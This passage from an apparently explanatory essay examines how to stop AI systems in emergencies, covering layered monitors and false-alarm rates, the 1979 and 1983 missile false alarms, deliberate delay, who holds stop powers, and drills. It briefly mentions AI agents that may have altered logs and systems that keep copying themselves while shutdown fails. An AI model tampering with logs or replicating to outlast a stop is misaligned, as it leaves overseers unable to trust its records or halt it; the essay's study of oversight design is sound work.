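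A second check that was equally accurate and made independent mistakes would leave about 10 real alarms and 100 false ones, raising the chance that an alarm is real to 9%. A third such check would raise it to about 91%. This is why OpenAI's layers can be useful even though the activation probes raise many false alarms. But AI reviewers built from similar models may make the same mistakes, and then each extra check would remove far fewer false alarms.

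Repeated false alarms can also slow the response to real ones. A monitor that checked a billion actions a month and wrongly stopped one in a million would make 1,000 needless stops a month, or about 33 a day. Staff who dealt with that many might start to ignore the alarms or switch off the trigger.

### The missile warnings of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of missiles. About six minutes after the warning appeared, they concluded that it was false. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system.

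The other famous case took place near Moscow on 26 September 1983. A Soviet satellite system reported that the US had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. About five minutes after the alarm, by his later account, he decided to report a malfunction. Soviet radars detected no missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

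Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack. Caution still made sense. A needless nuclear strike could have started a war that killed hundreds of millions of people. Waiting a few minutes for the radars risked losing some missiles on the ground, though others would have survived on submarines. If F is 99 times as large as D, the threshold is 99%, and a single new satellite system can hardly provide that much confidence.

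### When deliberate delay helps

The delay helped in both cases because better evidence was available within minutes. The officers in 1979 could compare the computers' display with sensors that didn't share the fault. Waiting is much less useful when no independent evidence is coming, such as when a company's only evidence is a log that its agents may have altered.

Delay is also more valuable before an action that nobody can reverse. A company that stops a test run by mistake can restart it the next day, but a government can't undo a missile strike on a data center or the deaths caused by a long power cut. A required delay before such measures would give officials time to look for a faulty sensor, ask the company involved or warn other countries.

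A small stop can make it safer to wait before a larger one. Suppose officials are considering closing a data center, and F and D are both 99, so the threshold for closing it is 50%. If they first disconnect the suspected agents from the network, waiting might become much safer, and D might fall to 1. The threshold for closing the data center then rises to 99%. Officials can therefore disconnect the agents within seconds of a weak warning, and wait for strong evidence before closing the data center.

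An adversary could learn how long a fixed delay lasts and plan around it. The delay also does more harm if the system can keep copying itself, so officials should stop the copying first if they can.

### Who holds the power to stop

The people closest to a system can usually stop it fastest, but they have the most to lose if it stops. A government has less money at stake but knows less about the system. The European Commission can already require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give the US homeland security secretary a similar power.

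Either side could abuse such powers. A government might declare an emergency to punish a company for criticising it, or to shut down a service that its opponents use. Uganda cut off public internet access two days before an election. A company could suspend a competitor's access to its model and claim that the competitor's agents were dangerous.

Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. The Next Web reports that OpenAI refused to give the two House Democrats its logs from the July incident, and that the EU's AI Office doesn't disclose whether it has used its powers. Without such records, outsiders can't tell whether a stop was necessary or whether somebody ignored a real alarm.

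Some safeguards don't slow the response, because they apply after the stop. A law can make an order expire within days, require a different person to renew it, and have a court review the evidence. Italy's order against ChatGPT, for instance, would have lapsed if the data protection authority's board hadn't confirmed it. Expiry dates don't help much if renewal becomes routine. In November 1979 President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran, and presidents were still renewing it more than 45 years later.

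### Whether drills make people faster

The clearest evidence that practice shortens a response comes from medicine. A hospital in Bristol introduced annual training for umbilical cord prolapse, a rare emergency that can cut off a baby's oxygen. The median time from diagnosis to delivery fell from 25 minutes to 14.5. The study compared a fairly small number of births before and after the training began, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

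Evacuations of the World Trade Center also became faster. The 9/11 Commission found that leaving the towers took more than four hours after the 1993 bombing, but under an hour for most people who were able to leave in 2001. The owner had introduced regular fire drills but had also improved the lighting and marked the stairs, so the faster evacuation can't be credited to the drills alone.

Drills can cause false alarms, as the exercise data in NORAD's computers did. They can also make people doubt a real warning. On 11 September 2001, air defence staff asked whether the first report of a hijacking was part of an exercise planned for that day. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response, because more staff were on duty.

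Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for AI incidents. A useful drill would run from the first sign until the agent stops, since OpenAI's September alert arrived on time but the automatic shutdown failed. Some drills should be unannounced and held at a weekend, when several of the July events happened.
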